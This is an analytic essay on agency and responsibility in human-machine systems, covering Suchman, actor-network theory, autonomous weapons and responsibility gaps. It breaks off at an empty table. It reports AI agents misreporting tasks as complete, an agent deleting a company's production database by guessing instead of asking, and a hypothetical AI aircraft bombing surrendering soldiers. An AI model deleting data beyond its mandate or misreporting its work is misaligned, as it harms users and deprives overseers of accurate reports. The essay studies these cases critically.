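The users and the machine therefore had very different access to what was happening, which Suchman called an asymmetry. The users could look at the paper, the copier and the screen, talk about them and change their minds. The program had only the answers to its opening questions and a few sensor readings. In conversation, a listener who has misunderstood usually shows it in the reply, and the speaker can correct it, but with the copier most signs of misunderstanding fell in the first column.

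### Whose intention was it?

This matters for attribution because users saw intentions in the machine that they had supplied themselves. One user read that she needed the "Bound Document Aid" and began to ask where it was. Before she had finished, a picture of it appeared on the screen, as if in answer. The picture came up when the program finished setting the control panel, and would have come up at that moment whatever she had said.

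Suchman connected this to an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to someone they believed was a counsellor, who answered at random. The students found advice in the answers. If two answers conflicted, a student might decide that the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper purpose. Human conversation works through joint effort, but here the students made all of it.

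A designer had chosen the copier's responses for a purpose. When the screen changed after the users loaded one page, the change reflected Fikes's general intention to guide anyone who had loaded a document. Nobody had judged that these users had loaded theirs correctly. Saying that "the machine" told them to go ahead leaves out both the designer's assumption and the users' own interpretation. This does not prove that machines cannot have intentions, but a person's strong impression that a machine has them is poor evidence that it does.

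The program also made the opposite mistake and treated its users as if they were following a plan they did not have. A log of the feeder and the Start button would have shown a loaded document, a request for four copies and a completed job. An investigator with only that log would conclude that the users got what they asked for. Such logs contain only what a machine could detect, so they may omit the explanation for an accident.

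### Situated action

Suchman's alternative starts from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two ways of navigating. In his account, a European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, waves, stars and birds as he meets them. He can point to the island at any moment but cannot describe his course. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the book based on her thesis, Suchman (1987) argued that everyone acts like the Trukese navigator, even if some of us talk like the European.

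Suchman defined situated actions as "actions taken in the context of particular, concrete circumstances". All actions have circumstances, and she claimed that a plan cannot settle in advance what to do in them. A plan is more like a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to look at it, and the traveller has to work out how the two correspond. Similarly, a shopping list specifies what to bring home but not which aisle to try first or what to do if the shop has no bacon.

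Suchman denied that plans control action in the way a program controls a computer, but many readers took her to be denying that people plan. People make plans, consult them, argue over them and use them afterwards to explain what they did, and each of these is itself an action taken in particular circumstances. Her wording partly invited the misreading. In the 1987 preface, she calls plans a "weak resource" for activity that is mainly ad hoc, and suggests that we invoke them only when someone presses us to justify ourselves. That seems too strong, since a chart does help a European navigator decide where to steer. When she reissued the book in 2007, she left the text almost unchanged but added footnotes to clarify wording that had caused confusion.

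With that correction, her view is compatible with assigning levels of automation. It implies that an assignment is incomplete until someone applies it to a particular situation. For example, an agent that must ask before doing anything destructive still has to recognise that deleting a particular volume at that moment would be destructive.

### Vera and Simon's objection

The best-known reply came from Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*. Herbert Simon had a stake in the debate, since he and Allen Newell had written what Suchman cited as the seminal statement of the planning model. Vera and Simon grouped Suchman with several other researchers, including some who built robots that reacted to their surroundings without detailed plans. They understood the group to claim that symbolic models cannot explain how people interact with the world, and that planning and representation are irrelevant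 to everyday activity. A symbolic model represents the world in structures that a program can store and manipulate.

They answered that symbolic systems already performed well in complex surroundings where they had to act quickly. They also argued that the robots supposed to show the opposite used many symbols themselves. If a robot registers a wall on its left and turns right, something inside it represents the wall. They thought sensitivity to circumstances was a reason to improve a system's symbols and update them faster rather than abandon them.

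Suchman replied to Vera and Simon in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). The editors of *The New Media Reader*, an anthology that reprints part of her book, cite this reply when they warn against the idea that she rejected plans or wanted AI researchers to do so. She wanted a different account of plans, as products of situated action and resources for it. If the editors are right, much of Vera and Simon's case was against a position she did not hold.

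Others thought that a disagreement remained. Clancey (1993), in *Situated action*, objected that the representations in a computer model are descriptions a human interpreter created and stored, and that we should not assume the brain uses anything similar. *Situated cognition*, a philosophical paper on the debate, judged that Vera and Simon had rebutted many of their opponents' claims but overlooked an important reading of those claims.

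On the engineering question, Vera and Simon seem to have been right. The photocopier study cannot show that symbolic systems are incapable of responding to circumstances, because the help system could detect so little of what was happening around it. With a microphone and a camera, it might have avoided some of its failures. Suchman's further claim, that no stored description of a situation could replace the situation itself, rests more on Garfinkel's sociology than on the tapes. The tapes do support a more limited conclusion that Vera and Simon could accept: a system that acts on its description of what a user wants can go badly wrong even when everything it detects fits that description.

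### What survives in the age of AI models

In 2007 Suchman wrote that her analysis applied equally to the latest conversational interfaces. Machines then still registered users mainly through a narrow set of actions that changed the machine's state, which is no longer true. A current AI model given the words "So it made four of the first?" could infer that there were more pages and explain the feeder. Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, describes the designer's project as giving a machine grounds for behaving in ways that others find reasonable and responsive. Designers have come much further in that project with AI models than they had with the copier, and it would be wrong to say that users of these models supply all of the sense in the exchange, the way Garfinkel's students did.

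Repairing misunderstandings has been harder. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied how people and AI models establish that they have understood each other. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures of this kind predicted breakdowns later in the conversation. The models had the user's words and could have asked about what was missing, so limited access to the user's situation was not the only problem.

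Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found something close to Suchman's garden path. They split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the model received everything at once. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it even as new information came in. Developers have since released much stronger models, so neither study's figures should be taken as a measure of the best current systems. The simulated users also could not notice a mistake and object to it, as a real person might.

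AI agents add a second asymmetry, because the user may see little of what the machine does. The copier's users could see the paper come out, but a person who gives an agent a long task may see only its summary. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that sometimes reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. A user may take such a report as confirmation, as the copier's users did when the screen changed, but with less chance of noticing that something is wrong.

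The deletion at PocketOS involved both kinds of misreading. The agent had far more information than the copier's help system, but it still guessed when it could have asked. Railway's API treated a valid token as proof of the customer's decision, much as the help system treated a page in the feeder as the whole document. PocketOS had not decided to delete its database, but anyone reading Railway's record of the request would have found a PocketOS token on it and could easily have concluded that the company had.

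## Suchman and Weber: autonomy as an effect of how people and machines are arranged

The PocketOS agent needed a token to delete anything, and the token was useless without an API that accepted it as sufficient permission. The ability to delete the database depended on how several companies had connected their products, and it is hard to attribute to any one part. On a relational view of agency, every capacity to act depends in this way on how the parts are connected. Suchman's photocopier study treated the user and the machine as two parties with different access to what was going on. By the time she republished it in 2007, she was also asking how people come to treat them as separate parties at all. In 2016, she and Weber asked the same question about autonomous weapons.

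### Where the relational view came from

The French sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon developed actor-network theory in the 1980s. They describe people and things in the same terms and count anything that affects what happens as an actor. Callon's *Some Elements of a Sociology of Translation* (1986) applies the theory to a project about scallops.

Three marine biologists wanted to restock Saint-Brieuc Bay in Brittany, where scallops were running out. In Japan they had seen larvae attach themselves to collectors hung in the water, where the young scallops could grow out of reach of predators. For this to work in Brittany, the larvae had to attach, the fishermen had to leave the young scallops alone, and other scientists had to accept the results. Some larvae attached in the early trials, and the fishermen's delegates agreed to the plan. The biologists took both groups as representative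 of the rest. Later, hardly any larvae attached, and the fishermen dredged up the scallops they were supposed to leave. Callon describes both failures in the same way, as cases where a few individuals had stood for a larger group that did not follow them.

Callon called this rule of description generalised symmetry. He wanted to stop analysts from deciding in advance that only the people in a story act, and not the things. The biologists gained and lost the ability to restock the bay depending on what the larvae and the fishermen did, so it would be odd to call it a personal ability.

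The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins reached a similar conclusion in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) by analysing how the crew of a jet airliner prepares to land. As the plane slows, the pilots have to change the shape of its wings at certain speeds, which depend on the plane's weight. They work out the weight, find the card for it in a booklet and slide small markers, called bugs, to the right places around the airspeed dial. Neither pilot then has to remember the speeds, because both can see where the needle is in relation to the bugs. Hutchins concluded that the cockpit as a whole does the remembering. A psychologist who tested each pilot's memory would miss both how the crew gets the speeds right and how it could get them wrong. If the crew made a mistake about the weight, every bug would be in the wrong place even though both pilots' dials agreed.

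Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist philosopher, makes the most radical claim, that agency "is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world". Suchman uses this line as an epigraph in *Agencies in Technology Design*. Barad draws the idea from Niels Bohr's account of measurement in quantum physics. Measuring a particle's position requires an instrument with rigidly fixed parts, but measuring its momentum requires a part that can recoil, so no instrument can measure both at once. Bohr inferred that a measured property belongs to the object and the apparatus together, and Barad adds that each apparatus makes its own "cut" between what observes and what is observed. For Barad, people and machines likewise become distinct agents only through a particular practice that separates them.

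Bohr's physics supports this less than it may seem to. Quantum mechanics doesn't stop an accident investigator from using several methods on the same accident and comparing the results. Barad's idea is still useful as a warning that a method of inquiry may set the boundary between person and machine before anyone looks at the evidence.

### Are people and things on a par?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked generalised symmetry in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992). They asked how Callon knew what the larvae did. He could interview fishermen, but for the larvae he had to rely on biologists, whose methods he was not qualified to check. Sociologists of science had spent years learning to examine scientists' claims instead of taking them on trust. Collins and Yearley thought that treating things as actors would make sociologists defer to scientists again, because only scientists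 can report on what things do.

Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that they were not attributing intentions to scallops, but refusing to start from a division between nature and society that they wanted to explain. This is a fair defence of their vocabulary, but it leaves open where the evidence about the things should come from. With AI agents this is a practical problem, because companies with a stake in the answer are likely to hold the logs an investigator needs.

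Suchman's reservation is different. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* she accepts that people and artefacts make each other what they are, but denies that they do so in the same way. People do the arranging, even though the arrangements also shape them. She also worries that analysts who talk about networks in general overlook some people's work. In *Agencies in Technology Design* she describes Margun Aanestad's research on keyhole surgery, where the surgeon works from a camera image on a monitor. Keeping the cameras, screens and instruments working together takes constant effort, mostly by nurses, who don't appear on the monitor and would also be missing from an account of "the surgeon and the system".

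Suchman calls what she studies instead "configuration". Another of her medical examples comes from Dawn Goodwin's research on anaesthesia. Before an operation, a patient keeps herself alive without help. As the anaesthetic takes effect, this capacity passes step by step to an arrangement of drugs, machines, routines and staff, and afterwards it passes back. While she is under, the staff act on signs from her body, so she is not simply passive. It doesn't help much to ask whether the patient or the ventilator "has" the capacity to keep her breathing. Goodwin can describe in detail how the capacity moved and who managed the transfer, and those details would matter if something went wrong.

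### From cybernetics to robots without plans

In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), Suchman and Weber apply these ideas to weapons with an openly political aim. They want to strengthen the case against automating weapons by widening the debate from the device to the arrangement around it. They start from the law, under which killing in war can be legal only if those who do it can tell combatants from civilians. Militaries were then investing in weapons that would choose their targets without human deliberation.

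Suchman and Weber begin with the history of the idea that a machine could be autonomous. In the Enlightenment tradition, autonomy belonged to individuals who reason and govern themselves. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, seemed to break with this. Asaro notes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that historians often date the field to two papers of 1943. In one of them, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour as the use of feedback, or signals from a goal, to correct course, as a target-seeking torpedo does. Four years later the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, four connected electrical units that adjusted their currents until the whole was stable again after a disturbance. In this sense the machine pursued stability, and nobody had to suppose that it had a mind.

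Behaviour-based robotics made a second break in the 1980s, when Rodney Brooks at MIT gave up the kind of planning used in Shakey and built robots controlled by simple loops between sensors and motors. One loop might turn the robot away from anything close while another kept it wandering, and together they got it around a cluttered room without a map or a plan. Given what Suchman had written about plans, she might seem to have reason to welcome this approach.

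Suchman and Weber are more critical. They argue in the opening of their preprint, extracted in *Crossing the line* on the blog Geographical Imaginations, that both movements challenged the Enlightenment picture of the individual but also repeated parts of it in the design of supposedly autonomous machines. The cyberneticists had shown that purposeful behaviour can come from a loop that includes the surroundings. Engineers then put the loop inside a machine and called the machine autonomous. A robot that wanders around a laboratory depends on people who built it, charge it, tidy the floor and carry it back when it gets stuck, but the description of what it can do leaves them out.

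A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, recommends Suchman and Weber's critique of both periods. It also quotes Erik Stayton, who argues similarly that self-driving cars cannot be completely autonomous until they build, monitor and pay for themselves and drive around for their own purposes. By that standard, no person is completely autonomous either, which Suchman and Weber would probably accept. An essay from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, questions whether humans are autonomous, because people's autonomy depends on external factors as much as machines' does.

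### The Pentagon's roadmap

To show the practical effects of the old idea of autonomy, Suchman and Weber closely read the 2013–2038 edition of the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*. Bode and Huelss describe it as a concrete plan for weapons with ever-increasing autonomy in the air, on land and at sea.

Suchman and Weber took one of their epigraphs from it. In the quoted passage, the department writes that research and development "are advancing" from automatic systems that require human control to autonomous systems that can decide and react without human interaction, and that it will carefully consider the implications. This wording presents autonomy as arriving without anyone deciding to build it, even though the department is paying for it. Suchman and Weber object to this, and they want readers to see the automation of warfare as something people are doing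 and could stop doing.

The Roadmap also defines automation by what it removes. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes a passage describing it as the use of technology "to decrease or eliminate specific human activities". The engineers' scales also treat automation as a reduction in what humans do, and Bradshaw and colleagues' objection to those scales applies here too. Someone still has to write the mission software, maintain the aircraft and decide what counts as a target, perhaps months before the flight.

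*Crossing the line* discusses the preprint alongside a New York Times report on a test of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile off California. A bomber crew launched the missile and at first directed it. Halfway to its destination, the missile cut communication with its operators and, with no human oversight, selected one of three ships and hit it. The Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous because people were sufficiently represented in targeting decisions. The physicist Mark Gubrud called it "artificial intelligence outside human control".

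Gubrud and the Pentagon agreed about much of what happened but disagreed about which parts to attribute to the missile and which to the crew. Examining the missile more closely would help, especially since its makers would not say how it chose among the ships. But it would not settle whether launching a weapon towards three ships is a decision about the one it hits.

### From attribute to effect

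Suchman and Weber's main proposal is that we treat agency and autonomy as effects of the practices and ways of talking that join people and machines or distinguish them from each other, and no longer as attributes inherent in a person or a machine.

The word "effects" implies two claims. The first is that what a person or machine can do depends on what they are connected to. Suchman puts this briefly in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a briefing she presented to a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons: "Different configurations make different capacities for action possible." The missile without its data links, for example, has different capacities from the missile with a crew who can call it back.

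The other claim is that the boundary between the machine's action and the person's depends partly on how people describe and organise the work. Engineers who write "the system selects a target" attribute the selection to the system. They could as truthfully write that the navy selects targets using criteria it loaded into a missile. The choice of words affects who will have to explain a mistake.

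The claim about capacities is easier to defend because one can test it by changing a connection and seeing what the parts can still do. The claim about boundaries is harder to test, and it can seem to imply that describing a missile differently could change what it is. Suchman and Weber need only claim that more than one boundary fits the facts and that people have reasons for choosing between them.

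The title of Suchman and Thimm's (2024) interview sums up the view that no machine acts outside of relations with humans. Taken alone, this is true but not very informative, because no person acts outside of relations with other humans either. The view becomes more useful when someone specifies the relations, as Suchman did in a written answer attached to her UN briefing. An ambassador had asked in a discussion paper whether a set of indicators could measure a weapon's level of autonomy. She answered that automation has degrees, but that there is a break where a system can select and attack targets and human control is no longer a built-in requirement. For her, a weapon is therefore either autonomous or not, depending on how the system includes people, regardless of how sophisticated its software is.

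### Two conclusions that seem to conflict

Suchman and Weber end the opening of their preprint by saying that we should pay attention to "the inseparability of human-machine agencies in contemporary war fighting" and must also mark out human agency and responsibility in politics, law and ethics. At first sight these demands look inconsistent, because it is unclear how anyone can mark out the human part if the agencies are inseparable.

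Suchman and Weber take their model from feminist scholarship. A feminist may argue that custom and institutions, more than nature, created most of the differences between men's and women's work. She can still insist on counting women's wages separately, because the division has had real effects on women that she could not show without separate figures. Similarly, someone can hold that no line between human and machine exists on its own and still insist that a court draw one.

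Inseparability describes how an outcome came about, whereas marking out responsibility means deciding, afterwards or preferably beforehand, who will have to answer for it. In the chapter's other epigraph, Barad says we are responsible for the world we belong to because it forms out of practices "that we have a role in shaping". On this reasoning, an engineer or a general answers for a configuration because they helped to make it and could have made it differently. A missile has no comparable role, although the people who design the next one will learn from it.

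### Correct software and reliable software

Suchman returned to the argument in *Il/legal War* (2025), a chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis. Much of the chapter repeats her UN briefing. International humanitarian law, the part of international law that limits how wars are fought, requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants. No treaty defines a civilian in terms that a programmer could turn into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention, as Suchman reads it, calls for common sense, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. The law leaves the rest to people on the spot. She calls this openness "strategic vagueness" and considers it a strength as long as those people have the necessary judgement.

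Suchman supports her argument with the work of the computer scientist David Parnas. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, and explained publicly why he thought nobody could trust such software. Suchman takes from his work a distinction between *correct* software, which does what its specification requires, and software that is *reliable* in use, which must also be able to assess whether the conditions assumed in the specification hold.

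If engineers specify that a system must fire at any object with a certain speed and heat signature, they can check in a simulator that it always does. But if the enemy launches cheap decoys with the same signature, the system will fire at those too, so it will meet its specification and still be useless. The engineers could learn about the decoys from repeated trials in realistic conditions or from experience in use, but for a missile shield that would mean rehearsing a nuclear war. *Il/legal War* gives this as one reason why the government eventually dropped the Initiative, and extends it to autonomous weapons, which would face enemies who try hard to defeat their designers' assumptions.

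The deletion at PocketOS fits the distinction. Railway's API was correct, since it did what its engineers had specified, but it could not assess whether a customer wanted the deletion. Railway had an advantage over a weapons designer because its mistake turned out to be reversible, and it changed the specification within days.

### Who controls the decision to fight?

*Il/legal War* adds an argument about the boundary of the configuration. Campaigners against autonomous weapons ask for meaningful human control over the choice of targets. Suchman supports them but points out that this demand covers only the people inside a military operation. A soldier could have full control over the choice of targets in a war that nobody should have started.

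Her case is the invasion of Iraq. In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in which a US intelligence official asked for help monitoring the private communications of UN delegates. The Americans wanted an advantage in winning support for a resolution authorising the war. The Observer published the story on 2 March. The invasion went ahead despite mass protests around the world. Prosecutors charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use it to challenge the war's legal basis in court.

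Suchman's chapter concludes that the relevant humans include everyone in whose name a government fights. Control in this wider sense would mean having institutions that can hold leaders to account for starting a war, and might include refusing to deploy a weapon because the war is illegal. This follows from the relational view, because decisions by parliaments and presidents are among the conditions that allow a missile to do anything. One weakness of the view is that it has no rule for when to stop adding people who made a difference. Someone investigating why a particular missile hit a hospital would need to start with a much shorter chain of causes.

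### If everyone acts, does anyone answer?

Critics fear that relational accounts give people an excuse. If we attribute an outcome to an arrangement of people, machines and institutions, each person in it can blame the others. Companies already shift blame this way after accidents, without relying on these accounts.

Hutchins's cockpit is a good test of the objection because the remembering there clearly involves two pilots, a booklet and some markers. Airlines and regulators still hold the captain responsible for the flight, because the job comes with authority over the cockpit and a duty to see that the crew does its checks. That responsibility has never depended on the captain personally remembering the speeds. Spreading agency across people and equipment therefore does not by itself spread responsibility, so the objection fails in its simplest form.

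It does succeed against anyone who expects the relational view to assign responsibility. People negotiated aviation's rule about captains, and no description of the cockpit, however detailed, would have produced it. Suchman and Weber say that we must mark out human responsibility, but we can't work out who is responsible just from the fact that people and machines are inseparable. Suchman's UN briefing comes closest to offering a criterion. Its key question is what conditions a configuration provides for human responsibility and accountability. An arrangement that gives an operator two seconds to veto an attack provides very poor conditions. Blaming the operator would be unfair, and the designers would have to explain why they gave a person a job that nobody could do.

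Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can use such systems as extensions of their own will, and that if they do, they keep both control and responsibility. This gives a simpler answer than Suchman and Weber's when a machine does roughly what its user wanted. But the PocketOS user wanted some routine work done in staging, and it is a stretch to call the deletion an extension of that person's will. Even if the user was employing the agent wrongly, we would still have to ask who had arranged for the user to have such an agent, with such a token nearby. To answer that, Wood's approach needs something like Suchman's.

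### Do machines need exact rules?

Another objection concerns a premise Suchman relies on heavily. In her briefing and again in *Il/legal War*, she argues that people direct themselves in conditions that no rule fully specifies, whereas a machine's self-direction depends on its designers' "unambiguous specification" of the conditions in which it should take each action.

This is false of the AI agents of 2026. Users give them loosely worded goals, and the agents choose steps nobody listed, in conditions nobody foresaw. No designer of the PocketOS agent had written a rule to delete volumes when credentials did not match. A text on military AI from Chatham House, a London policy institute, defines autonomous systems as ones that reason probabilistically, guess at the best course of action and may behave differently when given the same input twice.

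Suchman anticipated part of this. In a note to the 2016 briefing she wrote that machine learning does not solve the problem, because learning algorithms rely on specified data formats while people face open-ended horizons of input. In the 2025 version the formats became "datasets". She knew about the new techniques, since in a piece published in April 2025 she called AI a highly mystifying label for practices that machine learning now dominates. But the note does not adequately support her claim. A finite dataset is not a set of exact rules for action, and models trained on one regularly handle requests that are not in it, just as people also learn from a finite amount of experience.

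Suchman could fall back on either of two claims. She could say that the exact specification is still there, in the code and the numbers that make up the trained model. That is true, but those numbers specify arithmetic, not the conditions for deleting a database, and one might say something similar about the chemistry of a brain. Or she could say that agents do act in unforeseen conditions but often act badly. The PocketOS agent is evidence for this. Its rule about destructive commands called for the on-the-spot judgement that Suchman describes, and the agent judged wrongly. But this replaces a claim about what machines must be like with a claim about how often they fail, which testers can measure and developers can reduce.

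Some of Suchman's conclusions go down with the premise, but most of them never needed it:

| Conclusion | Needs the premise about exact rules? | Where it stands now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people can direct themselves where rules run out | Yes | False of current AI agents, though they may lack moral autonomy |
| No autonomous weapon could ever tell civilians from combatants lawfully | Yes, as a claim of impossibility | Reduced to the claim that nobody has yet shown one that can |
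| Simulated tests cannot establish that a weapon will be reliable in battle | No; it rests on Parnas | Unaffected |
| Faster automation leaves people less time for judgement | No | Unaffected where the time really does shrink |
| Autonomy is a capacity of a configuration | No | Unaffected |
| Law and politics must mark out who is responsible | No | Unaffected, because it is a demand and not a prediction |

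The second row matters most for policy. Suchman told the UN that the problem of identifying lawful targets was at best unsolved and at worst unsolvable, and that she thought it unsolvable. If it is only unsolved, a ban needs some other support, which she provides by putting the burden of proof on those who want to build the weapons. Their success with coding agents would not meet that burden. Software developers can run an agent on thousands of practice tasks and check the results, whereas combatants out of uniform are trying not to be recognised. Human soldiers also find these combatants increasingly hard to identify, so defenders of the weapons would answer that the weapons should be compared with soldiers rather than with perfection.

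Parnas's distinction becomes more troublesome with AI agents. Engineers could at least check the correctness of traditional software against its specification. When an agent is told to tidy up a staging environment, no document lists every correct action, so engineers have much less to check its behavior against. Anyone who uses the agent therefore has to rely on how it interprets the situation.

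### The deletion as a configuration

For Suchman and Weber, "How autonomous was the PocketOS agent?" would be an incomplete question. The agent's power to do lasting damage depended on decisions that people at other companies had made, some of them long before the task began. With the same model, instructions and bad guess, Railway would have refused the request if the token had worked only for web domains. If Railway's 48-hour delay had already existed, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion. If Railway had kept no off-site backups, three months of bookings would have been permanently lost.

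The view also explains why "The agent did it" and "PocketOS deleted its own database" both sound right. Each places the boundary of the actor around a different part of the same arrangement. Railway's servers treated whatever held PocketOS's token as PocketOS. Crane placed the boundary around the model when he published its "confession", and the classifier at the AI Incident Database did much the same when it gave the main cause as "AI". Railway's phrase "rogue customer AI" assigns the agent to the customer and omits Railway's own API. None of these descriptions is simply a mistake, but each makes it easier to ask some people for an explanation than others.

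Suchman would also ask whose work people overlook when they call an agent autonomous. A measurement of how much the agent can do without human involvement would leave out the Saturday Crane spent rebuilding bookings, the extra work at the rental counters and the work Railway's engineers did to recover the data.

On the relational view, we look for responsibility among those who made the connections and could have made them differently, including PocketOS, Railway, Anysphere and Anthropic. The user who set the task is probably well down the list, unless that user had also saved the token. But the relational view does not settle how much any of them is to blame. Railway's quick change to its API shows that it had control over that part of the arrangement. Whether it should have made the change sooner depends on what it had reason to expect of its customers' agents. To judge that, we need an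 account of knowledge and fault, which Suchman and Weber do not supply.

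## The case that some machine actions leave no one responsible

Some philosophers think that machines that learn from experience will cause harms for which no one is responsible, because everyone involved had too little control or knowledge. Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap* and set out the argument that later writers have built on.

### Matthias's argument

With an ordinary machine, responsibility passes from the manufacturer to the operator along with control. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do and decide how to use it, and therefore answers for the results. Matthias applies this even to candles. Someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

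Now suppose that a rover on Mars photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was reasonable and the code correct, and that the rover relied on pictures it had taken since landing. In paraphrase, Matthias reasons as follows:

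1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict some of what it will do.
4. So they do not have enough control over that behaviour.
5. So they are not responsible for it.

Matthias concludes that we must attribute such behaviour to the machine, not to its designer or operator. We then know that the machine acted, but we still haven't found anyone to answer for what it did. He means the argument to cover legal liability too, but it is more plausible for blame, because liability may not require fault.

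### How programmers lose control

Matthias supports the third premise by going through the main ways of making a program. Each method gives the programmer less control than the one before it.

| Kind of program | What the programmer does | What the programmer loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural program | Writes every instruction | Nothing; the programmer can inspect and correct each line |
| Expert system | Writes facts and rules, from which the program draws conclusions | Control over the order in which the program uses the rules |
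| Neural network | Shows the program examples while it adjusts numerical weights | The ability to read what the program has learned, leaving only tests |
| Reinforcement learning | Lets the program learn by trial and error, often while in use | The ability to finish testing, or to rule out errors |
| Genetic programming | Sets up a simulated evolution that produces the program | Authorship of the code itself |
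| Autonomous agent | Sends the program to act somewhere else | The ability to watch it and step in |

Reinforcement learning matters most to his argument. He describes a ninety-floor building with sixteen lifts. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the control program should learn to keep idle lifts there, and afterwards it should learn to stop doing so. It can learn this only by trial and error, so some people will wait too long, such as an executive who waits half an hour and misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will become as short as possible, but not that this executive will get a lift.

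The table combines several kinds of loss, and not all of them make a program harder to predict. A network that reads handwritten postcodes may have a well-known error rate even if no one can interpret its inner workings. Programs written line by line can also surprise their programmers, which is why Parnas distrusted the software for the missile shield. Developers of current AI models usually finish most of the training before release, so they can test a more stable system than Matthias's lift. But they cannot test an agent on every file, web page or instruction it may come across.

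### Sparrow's weapon

Even if Matthias is right that nobody is responsible, he still has to show that this is a problem. He mentions an older kind of rover, which a technician steers from Earth by radio. The signals take twenty minutes, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for this accident and society bears the cost, and he sees no responsibility gap there. He needs to explain why harm by a learning machine should call for a responsible person when this accident does not.

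In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The bombing is not a case of mistaken identity, and the AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He then rules out each candidate for that responsibility.

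Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers are responsible. But he argues that if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. He adds that the more the weapon learns for itself, the less its choices reflect the programmers' work. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison is weak because grown children can be held responsible for their actions, while the weapon, on his own account, cannot.

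An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells will miss and is responsible when they do. Sparrow thinks this reasoning covers the weapons of 2007 but would not cover a weapon that really chose its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence the choice without determining it. However, an officer can be responsible for leaving a choice to a weapon without determining what it chooses. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's inference, arguing that the military chain of command offers a way to assign responsibility.

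Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if it is a fit target of punishment, and that punishment must make it suffer in a way that could move us to pity. We could dock a robot's wages or lock it up, but he doubts that it would suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots. Suffering seems the wrong test, because a murderer who did not mind prison would still be guilty. A better reason not to hold the machine responsible is that nobody has shown that it governs itself by reasons of its own.

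Sparrow's argument depends on a middle region, where a machine is autonomous enough to free the officer from responsibility but not enough to bear it itself. He says child soldiers are already in this region, since their commanders do not fully control them and they are too young to answer for what they do. But we do blame the commanders. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them in combat. The conviction did not depend on what the children went on to do. An officer who deploys a weapon in Sparrow's middle region could be guilty in the same way.

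### The desire to punish

Outside war, no general rule requires someone to answer for every death. Danaher's concern in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) is different. He argues that people will want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

Danaher separates the problem of punishment from that of compensation, which insurance or strict liability can solve. An insurance payout does not satisfy someone who wants the guilty punished. Danaher argues that people generally want this, citing psychological research in which they punished according to desert even when they said they favoured deterrence. But he thinks that a person deserves punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. As robots act more independently, fewer of their programmers will meet this condition when harm occurs. If large teams build the robots, any remaining blame will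 also be divided among many people.

Someone who believes in retribution might reply that if nobody deserves punishment, no deserved punishment is missing. Danaher accepts this but worries about what people will do with their unsatisfied desire to punish. They may pick a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that punishes nobody. He also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution to argue that preventing harm matters more.

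One possible solution is to hold the heads of robotics companies responsible for their products, as military commanders are for their troops. Danaher warns that this can punish people who do not deserve it. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

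Danaher also considers whether building a highly autonomous robot might itself be reckless. He answers that it would be unfair to call it reckless if the robot's behaviour were beyond what its designers could reasonably expect, and that we do not blame the makers of other useful devices for every misuse. This defence applies to a careful company surprised by what its robot did, but not to one that knew its robot sometimes hurt people and sold it anyway, since recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

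### Four different gaps

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher write mainly about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that three other kinds of responsibility can also be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
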